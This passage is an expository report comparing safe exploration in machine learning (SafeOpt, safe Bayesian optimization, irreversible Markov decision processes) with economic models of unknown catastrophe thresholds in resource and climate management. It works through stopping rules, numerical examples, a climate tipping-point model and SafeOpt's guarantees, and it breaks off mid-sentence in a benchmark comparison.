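# Safe exploration in machine learning and the economics of unknown catastrophe thresholds

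## What problem do the two literatures share?

In machine learning, safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial when some trials would do serious or permanent harm. Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s, mostly for natural resources and pollution. They ask how hard to push a system that will collapse if pushed past an unknown point.

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) models the use of a shared resource, with a coastal freshwater reservoir as its main example. Rain and snowmelt refill the reservoir every year, and several users pump from it. If the water table falls too low, salt water comes in and spoils the reservoir permanently, but the geology is too complicated for anyone to work out at what level this would happen. No salt has come in yet, so the users know that their present level of pumping is safe. They must decide whether to pump more,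 and if so, how much more and in how many steps.

A reservoir poses the problem when salt water can intrude abruptly, at a level that depends on underground flows nobody has mapped. Managers who can watch salt seep in gradually can cut their pumping in time, as Tsur and Zemel (2002) point out in *Endangered aquifers*, and those who know the critical level can stay above it.

Both literatures study a variable that somebody can raise. Raising it brings a benefit, but there is a limit whose position nobody knows, and no second chance after crossing it. This report calls the limit the threshold, and the highest level tried so far without catastrophe the highest safe level. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) analyses the same problem for a website that sends more and more newsletters until a subscriber quits for good. A physician who tries stronger therapies on a patient faces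 nearly the same problem, but a painful session need not end the treatment, so the limit is often a rule that people impose rather than a point of no return.

### The economist's version

Economists represent the manager's belief about the threshold as a probability distribution, called the prior before an experiment and the posterior after the evidence has come in. Suppose the reservoir can yield at most 10 units of water a year and the manager thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. After a year at 4 units without salt, the manager rules out everything below 4 and spreads the belief evenly over 4 to 10. A threshold at 5 is still as likely as one at 9. Diekert calls this affirmative learning, because a trial shows only whether the new level is safe, not how near the threshold is. Diekert gives the example of blowing up a balloon. People know from experience roughly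 what size is safe, but not when the balloon in their hands will burst.

The hazard rate at x is the probability density of the threshold at x, given that it does not lie below x. If F(x) is the prior probability that the threshold lies below x, and f(x) is its density, the hazard rate is f(x)/(1 − F(x)). In the reservoir example, it equals 1/(10 − x). Going from 0 to 1 unit carries a one-in-ten chance of ruin, going from 4 to 5 carries a one-in-six chance, and going from 9 to 10 makes ruin certain. Each safe step therefore makes the next step of the same size more dangerous.

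Discounting means giving later payoffs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, a payoff one year from now counts for 95 percent as much as the same payoff today, and a payoff fourteen years from now counts for about half as much. A payoff of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

The economist then asks which plan yields the largest expected sum of discounted payoffs. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives the best next step for each possible value of the highest safe level, together with a proof that no other rule does better on average. Catastrophe counts as a loss to be weighed against gains, and no amount of risk is ruled out in advance. Diekert shows that even when the planner knows the threshold, the best plan is to cross it deliberately if it is so low that using the reservoir safely forever is worth less than emptying the reservoir once.

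### The machine-learning version

Machine-learning researchers usually assume that something measurable gives warning. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers, among other cases, choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each pattern x has an unknown value f(x), which a trial measures with some noise, and f(x) must not be below a fixed limit h in any trial. The distance between the measured value and h is the safety margin. The reservoir's users would be in this position if they had a gauge that showed how close the salt had come.

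Measurements at one setting can be used to predict the effects of another only if similar settings have similar effects, so every method needs an assumption about smoothness. A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If a patient's comfort is 7 points at 3 milliamperes and can fall by at most 2 points per milliampere, then it is at least 5 points at 4 milliamperes, even if no one has tried that current.

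A Gaussian process expresses smoothness through a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. A covariance function, or kernel, determines how closely the values at two inputs move together. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gaussian process as the usual model in its field, which searches for good settings with as few costly experiments as possible. Prior and posterior mean the same as before, but the belief is now about a curve instead of a single number. After a few trials, the posterior gives a predicted value and an uncertainty at every untried setting, with less uncertainty near the settings already tried. A confidence interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, here the prediction plus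 or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. A prediction of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a multiplier of 2 gives an interval from 6 to 8, which lies entirely above a limit h of 5.

The researcher wants to find a good setting without ever trying an unsafe one. Learning starts from a safe seed set, the settings known beforehand to be safe, and stays inside a certified-safe set, those that the confidence bounds show to be safe. No algorithm can guarantee finding the best setting overall, because a band of unsafe settings may separate it from the seed set. The benchmark is therefore the best setting that a safe procedure could reach. For Sui and colleagues, a solution is an algorithm with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and, after a bounded number of rounds, the algorithm's recommendation is within a chosen error of that benchmark. The user picks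 δ, a small number. The guarantee does not cover the rewards that the patient gets along the way.

Trials in this setting don't change the environment, but in many physical systems they do. Researchers model those systems as Markov decision processes, in which actions move an agent between states with given probabilities and yield rewards. A model helicopter, for example, might be on the ground, in the air or wrecked, and the controls change the probabilities of moving between these states. Such an environment is ergodic if every state can be reached from every other or, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) put it informally in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The helicopter's environment is not ergodic, because a wrecked helicopter can't fly again. Neither is a ski slope that ends in a valley without a lift. Most earlier exploration algorithms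 assumed ergodicity, so their guarantees fail on real machines. Moldovan and Abbeel look for the policy that explores best among those that keep the probability of returning to the starting state above a chosen level.

A rule of this kind is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of violation at a chosen level, whatever the gains from exceeding it. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea into optimization in 1959. If the reservoir's users cap the risk of salt at 1 percent, the cap stays there whether the extra water is worth a thousand dollars or a billion. An economist who maximises expected payoff would find that strange, and would want to know how much it costs to remove the last fraction of a percent of risk.

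### Is it safe to stand still?

Economists model sudden collapse in two ways, which differ in whether it is safe to stay at a level already reached. In the unknown-threshold model, collapse comes when the variable first exceeds a fixed level. The chance of having survived so far is 1 − F(m), where m is the highest level reached and F is the cumulative probability distribution of the threshold. A manager who never goes above m again runs no further risk. In the hazard-rate model, collapse arrives at random, at a rate per year that depends on the current level. The chance of survival therefore falls every year, even if the level stays the same. A reservoir with a steady hazard of 2 percent a year has a 37 percent chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 2 percent chance of lasting two hundred.

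Both models contain a hazard rate, which can cause confusion. In the unknown-threshold model, it is a risk per unit of level and becomes a risk per year only when the level moves. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, derive this for an aquifer whose stock is falling to new lows. The risk per unit of time is the hazard at the current stock multiplied by the excess of pumping over natural recharge, so it is zero when pumping only matches recharge.

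*Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, a later review (Tsur and Zemel, 2012), traces the two models to different kinds of uncertainty. A threshold is fixed, but the manager doesn't know where it is. An outbreak of disease that requires both pollution and certain weather is itself random, and experience can't remove that randomness. The two kinds of uncertainty can also lead to sharply different advice. If the manager's actions don't affect the hazard and a collapse would leave nothing of value, the hazard has the same effect as greater impatience and favors using up the resource faster, whereas an unknown threshold gives the manager a reason to be cautious.

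Diekert objects that the hazard-rate model makes disaster inevitable, even if everyone stops extracting or polluting. (Strictly, this requires that the hazard not fall away to zero as they cut back.) Liski and Salanié (2026) criticize both models in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. The unknown-threshold model assumes that a planner learns immediately whether a step was safe, which they think fits most real cases badly. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, may have passed its critical temperature decades ago without anyone being able to tell. They therefore add a random delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe, and they use the term "legacy" for the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet appeared. With no delay, their model reduces to the unknown-threshold model. If the planner knows that the threshold has already been crossed,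 it becomes a hazard-rate model. The appropriate version depends on the system, and immediate learning seems a reasonable assumption for a patient who feels pain within seconds.

The same split appears in the machine-learning work, though researchers there do not describe it in these terms. The function in Sui and colleagues' problem is fixed, so a safe setting stays safe however often one returns to it. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example where an agent that keeps repeating one action is sure to end up in a state it cannot leave, while another policy passes through some of the same states at a tolerable risk. They conclude that safety is a property of whole policies, not of single states or actions.

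### From 1976 to the present

Both economic models go back to 1976. Murray Kemp studied how fast to eat a cake of unknown size, a problem in which every bite brings the end nearer and the only safe course is to eat nothing. Maureen Cropper published a similar model of a resource deposit, along with a model of catastrophic pollution in which, as Tsur and Zemel describe it, disaster may strike whether the stock of pollution is rising, falling or constant. In 1994 Tsur and Zemel added a resource that refills. Their manager can pump at the rate of recharge forever without any risk. For the first time, the manager could stop drawing the resource down and still earn an income, which made where to stop an interesting question. Tsur and Zemel extended the analysis to global warming in 1996.

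Bayesian optimization, the branch of machine learning that Stenger and colleagues survey and trace to a 1964 paper by Harold Kushner, is older than either economic model. The work on safety came decades later. Moldovan and Abbeel published their treatment of irreversible mistakes in 2012, Sui and colleagues published their algorithm for a certified-safe set in 2015, and Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues applied safe Bayesian optimization to robotics and control in 2016.

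The two lines of work have had little contact. In a 2018 machine-learning paper, Johari and Schmit modelled a platform whose users each have a hidden tolerance and leave for good once the platform exceeds it. The platform maximises expected discounted reward. This is the economists' unknown-threshold problem, and Diekert had published a version of it in 2017. Johari and Schmit wrote that they knew of only one other work on the same setting, and it was not Diekert's. They did compare their problem with safe reinforcement learning, which differs in that the learner usually starts with a known safe region and must treat safety as a hard constraint.

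### A small example

The problem can be reduced to a simple model. Let x be the level of use, between 0 and 1. The threshold T is equally likely to lie anywhere in that interval, and at the start the highest level known to be safe is 0. Each period yields a payoff of x. If x exceeds T, that period still yields x, but every later period yields nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

The timing follows Diekert. In Johari and Schmit's model, the platform also loses the payoff of the period in which it crosses the threshold, which changes the numbers slightly. Diekert checks both conventions and finds that the same kind of plan is optimal under each.

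Staying at a safe level x forever is worth 20x. A planner who could see T would settle exactly there, unless T were below 0.05, when taking 1 once and losing everything afterwards would be worth more. Averaged over all possible values of T, this planner's outcome is worth just over 10. A planner who cannot see T must do worse. On a first step from 0, every extra 0.1 of use adds 2 to the value of surviving but lowers the chance of surviving by ten percentage points, and the planner gets no warning as use approaches T. To turn the example into the kind of problem Sui and colleagues study, one would have to add a noisy reading of the remaining distance to T and replace the loss after a crossing with a cap on the probability of crossing.

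## How far should a planner go when only crossing reveals the threshold?

In the small example, the planner earns nothing at 0 and faces certain ruin at 1, so the best plan lies somewhere between. To find it, the planner has to compare, at every level, what going slightly higher would add with what it would put at risk.

### The stopping rule

Liski and Salanié give the rule for a planner who controls a stock, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide. The stock is x, and its net increase per year is q. The yearly payoff u(q, x) rises with q, because factories that emit also produce goods, and it usually falls with x. If the planner discounts the future at a rate r per year, holding the stock at x forever is worth u(0, x)/r.

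Suppose x is the highest level so far, no catastrophe has followed, and the planner considers adding a tiny amount ε before stopping again. The addition itself brings a benefit of ε · u_q, where u_q is the rate at which the payoff rises with q. The larger stock then changes the payoff by ε · u_x in every later year, which is worth ε · u_x/r in total. Per unit added, the gain is

g(x) = u_q(0, x) + u_x(0, x)/r.

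The threshold lies within the added stretch with probability ε · h(x), where h is the hazard rate. If it does, the planner loses D(x) = u(0, x)/r − V(x), where V(x) is the value of whatever remains after the catastrophe. Adding more pays as long as g(x) is larger than h(x) · D(x), so the planner should stop where

g(x) = h(x) · D(x).

This version assumes that catastrophe follows a crossing at once. A delay would shrink the right-hand side, because the planner discounts a later loss.

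A carbon budget, one of Liski and Salanié's applications, illustrates the rule. Suppose that the total emissions needed to trigger catastrophe are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units, and that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. After x units of emissions without a catastrophe, the hazard rate is 1/(1,000 − x). If an intact climate is worth as much as 800 units of emissions, the rule becomes 1 = 800/(1,000 − x). The planner stops at 200 units, having accepted a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

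In the small example, raising the level permanently by one unit would be worth 20. The hazard rate is 1/(1 − x), and a planner who crosses at x still collects that period's payoff, so crossing loses 19x. Setting 20 equal to 19x/(1 − x) gives x = 20/39, or about 0.513.

### A range of resting points

Call the level that satisfies the stopping rule E. Call N the level where g(x) = 0, which is where the planner would settle if there were no catastrophe to fear. N can be infinite if more is always better. E is never above N, because the risk can only lower the best stopping point. Liski and Salanié assume that g falls as the stock grows and that h and D never fall, so there is only one E and one N. For a planner whose present level is also the highest so far, the best path is then as follows:

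- Below E, raise the stock towards E.
- Between E and N, keep the stock where it is forever.
- Above N, lower the stock towards N.

Tsur and Zemel first obtained this result in 1994, and Liski and Salanié prove it under weaker assumptions. In the third case, the planner cuts back for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Carbon dioxide does ordinary damage at every level, and above N that damage alone justifies the cuts.

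In the middle case, the planner does best to stay at its present level rather than move to a single best one, because neither going up nor going down is worthwhile. Going up gains g(x) per unit but risks catastrophe, and above E the risk outweighs the gain. Going down gives up g(x) per unit without making anything safer, because with no delay the planner already knows that the present level is safe.

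In the small example more use is always better, so the planner should stay at any inherited safe level of 0.513 or higher. Suppose two managers have identical reservoirs and beliefs, but one inherits a safe level of 0.6 and the other 0.9. Both should stay where they are, which leaves the first with a resource worth 12 and the second with one worth 18. Raising use from 0.6 to 0.9 would expose the first manager to a 75 percent chance of ruin. The second is better off only because a predecessor successfully took a gamble that neither manager would take now.

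Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, find the same structure for greenhouse gases. If the stock of gases starts inside the interval, emissions should equal the rate at which nature removes them. If it starts outside, it should move steadily to the nearer endpoint. A planner who ignored the risk would head for a single level from any starting point. They also show that the interval can be calculated without first finding the optimal policy, which is usually harder.

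The interval arises only in the unknown-threshold model. In Liski and Salanié's version of the hazard-rate model, the stock converges to a single level from every starting point, and the planner's caution depends on how much worse the catastrophe would be at a higher level. The stopping rule above instead uses the whole loss multiplied by the chance of causing it.

The assumption about the hazard rate also matters. If the planner thought the threshold lay either near 0.2 or near 0.9, the hazard would drop sharply after 0.2. A level just short of 0.2 might then be a good place to stop and 0.3 a bad one, because a planner who had reached 0.3 could go much further at almost no risk. The resting points would no longer form a single interval.

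### One jump or many small steps?

The stopping rule determines where to stop but not how to get there. Diekert shows that, contrary to common sense, small steps are not the best approach for a sole user who can move freely.

Let s be the highest safe level and d the size of the next step. The user can choose any level up to R, the whole resource. Write L(x) for 1 − F(x), the prior probability that the threshold lies above x. With beliefs updated as in the reservoir example, the chance of surviving a step of size d is L(s + d)/L(s). The value V(s) of having s as the highest safe level satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position through the best next move and the value of the position that follows:

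V(s) = max over d of { u(s + d) + β · [L(s + d)/L(s)] · V(s + d) }.

Here u is the payoff from a period's use and β is the discount factor. The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, a difficulty Diekert avoids by looking at users who stop. A user who chooses d = 0 learns nothing and faces the same problem in the next period, so the best choice is again d = 0. At any such resting level, V(s) is u(s)/(1 − β). Resting levels exist because close to the top there is little left to gain, while the next step covers much of the remaining probability for the threshold's location. If the hazard rate never falls, these levels form an unbroken range up to R.

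We still have to show that the user should enter this range in one step. In the small example, the user could jump from 0 to 0.526 or pause for one period at 0.3 on the way. With the pause, the chance of surviving the first step is 0.7 and the chance of then surviving the second is 0.474/0.7. The product is 0.474, the same as the chance of surviving the jump. Since learning is affirmative, pausing gives the user no warning that could make the second step safer.

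The pause's one advantage is that it delays the risk of the second step by a period. The user is therefore more likely to have a working resource in the second period, which is worth 0.95 × (0.7 − 0.474) × 0.526, or about 0.11. But the jump yields 0.526 in the first period, about 0.23 more than the slower plan's 0.3, so the jump is better overall.

Diekert proves that taking a single step is always better than splitting it into smaller ones. A user who pauses halfway and plans to continue must expect the extra payoff from the second step to outweigh its risk. That risk is smaller when judged from the starting point, because the threshold may lie in the first stretch, in which case the second adds no danger. So if the second step is worth taking later, it is also worth taking now. The same argument, applied repeatedly, rules out any longer sequence of steps.

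Moving in small steps can considerably reduce a plan's value. Going from 0 to 0.5 in five equal steps and then staying there is worth 4.84, while going there in one step is worth 5.25. The chance of ruin is one half either way.

Diekert notes that similar results have turned up elsewhere. In 1965, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied when gamblers should expose themselves to chance in as few rounds as possible. In 1983, John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser showed that a seller who doesn't know what buyers would pay should quote each of them a single take-it-or-leave-it price, if the seller can commit to it.

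### Solving the small example

A planner who jumps from s to a target y and then stays there can expect y + 19 · y · (1 − y)/(1 − s). The first term is the payoff of the jump itself, which the planner collects in any case. The second is the discounted value of all later periods, multiplied by the chance of surviving. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives

y = 1/2 + (1 − s)/38.

A planner starting at 0 jumps to about 0.526 and accepts a 52.6 percent chance of ruin. The plan is worth 5.26 on average, a little over half of what a planner who could see the threshold would get. The target equals the starting level at s = 20/39, or about 0.513, the same level as under the stopping rule. A planner starting any higher stays put.

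| Highest safe level | Best target | Chance of ruin | Value of the best plan | Value of staying put |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.526 | 52.6% | 5.26 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.521 | 40.1% | 6.45 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.516 | 19.3% | 8.42 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.513 | 2.6% | 10.01 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% | 12 | 12 |

The optimal step beyond the known safe level shrinks as that level rises. Diekert proves this for a hazard rate that never falls and a payoff function that satisfies a standard condition for a maximum. A user with a high safe level has more to lose and less to gain from going further, and if the hazard rate is rising, each further unit is also more dangerous. In Diekert's words, "the more the decision maker knows, the less she wants to learn." A user who survives the first step therefore stops for good and never finds out how much higher the threshold is.

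In the table, a planner who starts from 0 ends up at 0.526, although one who inherited 0.513 would stay there. This happens because the planner collects the payoff for the period of the jump even if the jump ends in ruin. Under Johari and Schmit's timing, where a crossing forfeits that payoff too, the best target is exactly 1/2 from every lower level.

A 53 percent chance of ruin looks reckless, and one might blame the discount factor. But patience hardly helps. For a general discount factor β of at least one half, the best target from 0 is 1/(2β). This is 0.625 for β = 0.8 and 0.505 for β = 0.99, and it never drops below 0.5. The gains from a higher level last forever, just like the losses from a collapse, so a more patient planner gives more weight to both. (At the other extreme, a planner with β of one half or less takes everything at once.)

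The user takes less risk when the payoff flattens out, so that the first units of use matter more than later ones. Diekert works out the case in which the payoff is the square root of use. With β = 0.95, the target for a user who starts from 0 falls to 0.351, and a user who starts at about 0.345 or higher stays there. Even an extremely patient user who starts from 0 would still accept a one-in-three chance of ruin, because that user has nothing to lose.

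### When several steps are better

Diekert's result depends on three conditions: overshooting by a little is as bad as overshooting by a lot, the user can move as fast as desired, and a collapse is final. If any of these fails, it can be best to proceed in several steps.

*Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (Rob, 1991) studies a new market of unknown size that firms enter in waves. An earlier version, *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market Under Uncertainty* (Rob, 1988), works out the details. Each unit of capacity costs c and has no other use. Customers pay 1 per unit until capacity exceeds the size of the market, at which point the price drops to zero. After each wave, everyone learns whether the market is full but not how much room is left. This is affirmative learning again, but here overshooting is not a disaster, because building ten units too many wastes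 the cost of ten units and customers go on using the rest.

If the size of the market is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a planner acting for society should fill a constant fraction of the remaining range in each period. With a discount factor of 0.95 and c = 4, the fraction is about 35 percent, so capacity rises to 0.35, 0.57, 0.72 and so on until the market is full. The planner never stops early because, although the hazard rate rises, the damage from a small enough overshoot is close to zero, so a small enough step is always worth taking. Competing firms fill only a sixth of the remaining range per period. Nobody pays them for the useful information their entry gives later firms.

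Diekert examines a less extreme case, in which a collapse leaves whatever the user has not yet taken, but that stock no longer refills. Because something survives, the user has less to fear from a collapse and is inclined to take larger steps. But a larger step also leaves less to live on if it causes a collapse. Taking several steps is best only if this second effect is strong enough. In Diekert's simulations with a square-root payoff, a sole user proceeds in several steps, and the first covers a much larger share of the total distance when β is 0.75 than when it is 0.95.

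Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, drop the assumption that a collapse is final. Their manager chooses a level of pollution, and crossing the threshold does damage that can be reversed at some cost. Their calculations suggest that an optimal series of experiments can cross the same threshold several times. As restoration becomes more expensive, the manager experiments more over some ranges of cost and less over others. A higher discount rate reduces experimentation, because the benefits of knowing more come later. When restoration is expensive, a manager with endless decisions ahead should stop experimenting at the same point as one with only two.

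A variation on the small example shows why repair makes such a difference. Suppose that a crossing causes a one-off loss of 2 in the next period, after which the resource works as before. After a crossing, the planner knows that the threshold lies below the level just tried and can keep searching between the highest level found safe, a, and the lowest level that has failed, b. The hazard rate just above a is 1/(b − a), the damage is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the gain from a permanently higher level is still 20 per unit. By the stopping rule, the planner should keep experimenting until b − a falls to 1.9/20, or about 0.1, whereas a planner who faces permanent ruin stops with almost half of the original range unexplored.

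A limit on speed also leads to several steps, though for a simpler reason. If the planner in the small example can raise the level by at most 0.1 per period, reaching the resting range takes five full steps and a short last one. Diekert points out that such a planner also ends up slightly lower. The last step goes from 0.5 to 0.513, because the planner chooses it when it already has more to lose.

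### Tipping points in a climate model

The climate is the most prominent case in which the planner cannot jump straight to a chosen level, because temperature responds slowly to emissions and replacing power plants takes time. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown temperature threshold to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the world economy and the climate. In the main runs, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C above the 1900 level. Warming from 2 to 2.1°C then carries a 4 percent risk of crossing the threshold, and warming from 3 to 3.1°C carries an 8 percent risk.

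In this model, crossing the threshold permanently changes how the climate works, and the planner then chooses the best policy for the new conditions. In one set of runs, crossing raises the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3 degrees to 4, 5 or 6. In another, it cuts the flow of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75 percent. Like the stopping rule, the equation for the best level of emissions includes the added chance of crossing times the loss from crossing. It also includes a term for the extra harm that today's emissions would do after a crossing, but that term is very small in the simulations.

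Without a threshold, the best policy lets warming peak at 3.3 degrees late in the 22nd century. The peak falls to between 2.8 and 3.0 degrees if crossing a threshold could strengthen warming, and to between 3.0 and 3.2 if it could weaken carbon removal. The best carbon tax for 2015 rises from about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide to as much as $14. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), also reports a reduction in peak warming of up to 0.5 degrees.

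These peaks apply only if the planner never meets the threshold. The prior implies a starting temperature of about 0.73 degrees in 2005, so a path that peaks at 3.3 degrees has a 73 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and one that peaks at 2.8 degrees has a chance of about 58 percent. Like the planner in the small example, the planner in this model reduces the risk but is far from avoiding it.

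The size of the effect depends heavily on the prior, which Lemoine and Traeger describe as a guess. If the prior rules out a threshold above 3 degrees, warming peaks just above 2.5 degrees in the runs with the most severe tipping points. As they raise the upper limit towards 9 degrees, the best policy approaches the policy that would be best without a threshold. Aversion to this kind of uncertainty changes the peak by less than 0.2 degrees.

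Lemoine and Traeger also use the model to test how much the interval of resting points depends on the planner's control over temperature. In a version where temperature responds to carbon dioxide at once, the planner holds it at the highest safe level for most of a century. The harm per unit of emissions jumps at that temperature because any further warming would risk crossing the threshold. The planner leaves this level only after cutting emissions has become much cheaper. With a realistic lag, the plateau disappears. Temperature peaks only when the concentration of carbon dioxide is already falling, and holding temperature at its peak would mean raising emissions again, which is rarely worthwhile.

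All these runs contain a single tipping point. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, allow for several that can affect one another. This nearly doubles today's best carbon tax and lowers peak warming by about 1 degree. Delaying the best policy until mid-century also costs nearly 150 percent more when tipping is possible.

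## How does safe Bayesian optimization enlarge a certified-safe set?

Safe Bayesian optimization assumes that the learner can measure the safety margin at any level already known to be safe. If the margin can change only at a limited rate, the learner can use these measurements to work out which further levels are safe before trying them. By contrast, a planner who learns about the threshold only by going past the highest level known to be safe risks crossing it with every step.

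### Certification by slope

Suppose the reservoir's users have a gauge that shows the margin. The true margin at level of use x is 0.9 − x, so the threshold is at 0.9, but the users don't know that. They know only that 0 is safe, and they assume that the margin falls by at most 1.5 per unit of use (the Lipschitz constant).

A reading at 0 gives a margin of 0.9. Even at the steepest possible slope, 1.5, the margin cannot run out before 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, so the users can certify every level up to 0.6. A reading at 0.6 gives a margin of 0.3 and extends the certified range to 0.8, and a reading at 0.8 extends it to 0.867. Each reading covers two thirds of the remaining distance to 0.9, so the certified range approaches 0.9 but never exceeds it. The planner in the small example accepted a 53 percent chance of ruin to reach 0.526. Users with a gauge can pass that level after one reading at no risk,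 provided they are right about the slope.

The speed depends on how closely the assumed constant matches the true slope, which is 1 here. Users who knew the true slope would get to 0.9 after a single reading. With a constant of 1.5 they need five readings to certify a level within 0.01 of the threshold, and with a constant of 3 they need twelve. (A constant below 1 would produce false certificates.)

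Real gauges are noisy. If the users can measure the margin only to within 0.03, they must subtract 0.03 from each reading before applying the slope. The edge then moves to 0.58, 0.773 and 0.838 and converges on 0.87. The levels between 0.87 and 0.9 are safe, but no method with this error can certify them. Taking more readings at the same level reduces the error slowly. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the users want an interval of two standard errors on either side, they need about 45 readings for an interval 0.03 wide and about 178 for an interval half that width.

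### One round of SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It uses a Gaussian process to pool noisy readings from different settings, so it does not have to measure each setting from scratch. It has to find a setting that is good as well as safe. In the 2015 version, a single function f measures both quality and safety. Higher values are better, and values below the limit h are unsafe. The learner chooses from a finite list of settings and starts with a safe seed set. Each round then goes as follows.

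1. Compute the Gaussian process's confidence interval for f at every setting. Keep only the part that overlaps with the interval from the previous round, so that intervals never widen.
2. Certify a new setting x′ if some setting x in the current safe set has a lower bound ℓ(x) high enough that ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the distance between the two settings.
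3. Find the potential expanders. These are certified settings whose upper bound u(x) is high enough that u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ not yet certified. If f turned out to be as high as the upper bound allows, a trial there would enlarge the safe set.
4. Find the potential maximizers, the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Any other certified setting is almost surely not the best.
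5. Among all the expanders and maximizers, try the setting with the widest interval.

Suppose a stimulator has settings 0.5 milliamperes apart, starting at 2. The patient's response must not fall below 5 points and can change by at most 2 points per milliampere. SafeOpt has certified the settings up to 3.5 and has these intervals:

| Setting (mA) | Interval for the response | Width | Potential expander? | Potential maximizer? |
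| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 5.4 to 6.2 | 0.8 | No | No |
| 2.5 | 6.0 to 7.0 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| 3.0 | 6.6 to 7.6 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.5 | 5.8 to 8.0 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |

The setting at 4.0 is not yet certified, because its best guarantee, which comes from 3.5, is only 5.8 − 1 = 4.8. Another trial at 2.0 is not worthwhile, because the response there is at most 6.2, below the 6.6 guaranteed at 3.0, and even a response of 6.2 would not certify 4.0. SafeOpt therefore tries 3.5, which has the widest interval. If the result narrows that interval to between 6.2 and 7.4, the guarantee at 4.0 rises to 5.2 and 4.0 joins the safe set.

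The safe set often stays the same for many rounds while repeated trials narrow the intervals. When the set grows, new expanders and maximizers may appear. A user who wants an answer accurate to ε can stop once no expander or maximizer has an interval wider than ε, and choose the setting with the highest lower bound.

### What the theorem guarantees

To say how well SafeOpt does, Sui and colleagues first define what any safe algorithm could achieve. Suppose a learner knows f to within ε at every setting in a set S. The one-step reachability operator gives the settings that the learner could then regard as safe:

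R_ε(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S satisfies f(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The closure R̄_ε(S₀) is the set obtained by starting from the seed set S₀ and applying the operator until it adds nothing more. In the reservoir example, with a seed set containing only 0, the first application of R₀ adds levels up to 0.6 and the second adds levels up to 0.8. The highest levels approach 0.9 in the closure R̄₀ and 0.87 in R̄₀.₀₃. The benchmark f*_ε is the highest value of f in R̄_ε(S₀).

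The main theorem holds for any function that satisfies the smoothness assumptions. With probability at least 1 − δ, two things are true together:

- f(x_t) ≥ h in every round t.
- After t* rounds, the recommended setting has a value of at least f*_ε − ε.

The number t* is the smallest t for which

t/(β_t · γ_t) ≥ C · (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε².

On the right, |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that a learner with perfect measurements could reach, and C is a constant that depends on the noise. On the left, γ_t is the most information that t trials could provide about f. It is small when f is smooth, because each trial then reveals a lot about nearby settings. The intervals extend √β_t standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Sui and colleagues set β_t to 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ), where B is an upper bound on how rough f is, as measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space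 (RKHS).

The proof divides the run into stages in which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, the widest interval among the candidates keeps shrinking. Once all the expanders' intervals are narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or the algorithm has already certified all of R̄_ε(S₀). Each enlargement adds at least one setting, so the number of stages cannot exceed the number of reachable settings, which is why that number appears in the bound.

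The probability in this theorem is over the noise, with f fixed and no prior over functions, whereas the economists' chance of ruin averages over all the places where the threshold might be.

The bound is too loose to predict running time. For 1,000 reachable settings, an accuracy of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds a trillion trials, even if γ were only 1. The intervals are also very wide, extending more than 200 standard deviations on either side of the prediction after ten trials. Experimenters therefore choose a much smaller number of standard deviations by hand, which makes the algorithm usable but means the theorem no longer applies.

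### Functions, films and rats

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB ignores safety and always tries the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. Safe-UCB uses the same rule but chooses only among certified settings, so it never tries a setting just to enlarge the safe set.

The synthetic test used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50-by-50 grid. Each algorithm ran on each function from 100 safe starting points, for 100 rounds each. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB hardly ever tried an unsafe setting, while GP-UCB did so regularly. SafeOpt found better settings than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes stopped at a local optimum because reaching a better one required trying settings just above the safety limit, which it passed over because their values were low. GP-UCB found settings better than the benchmark, as expected, because it was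 free to try unsafe settings.

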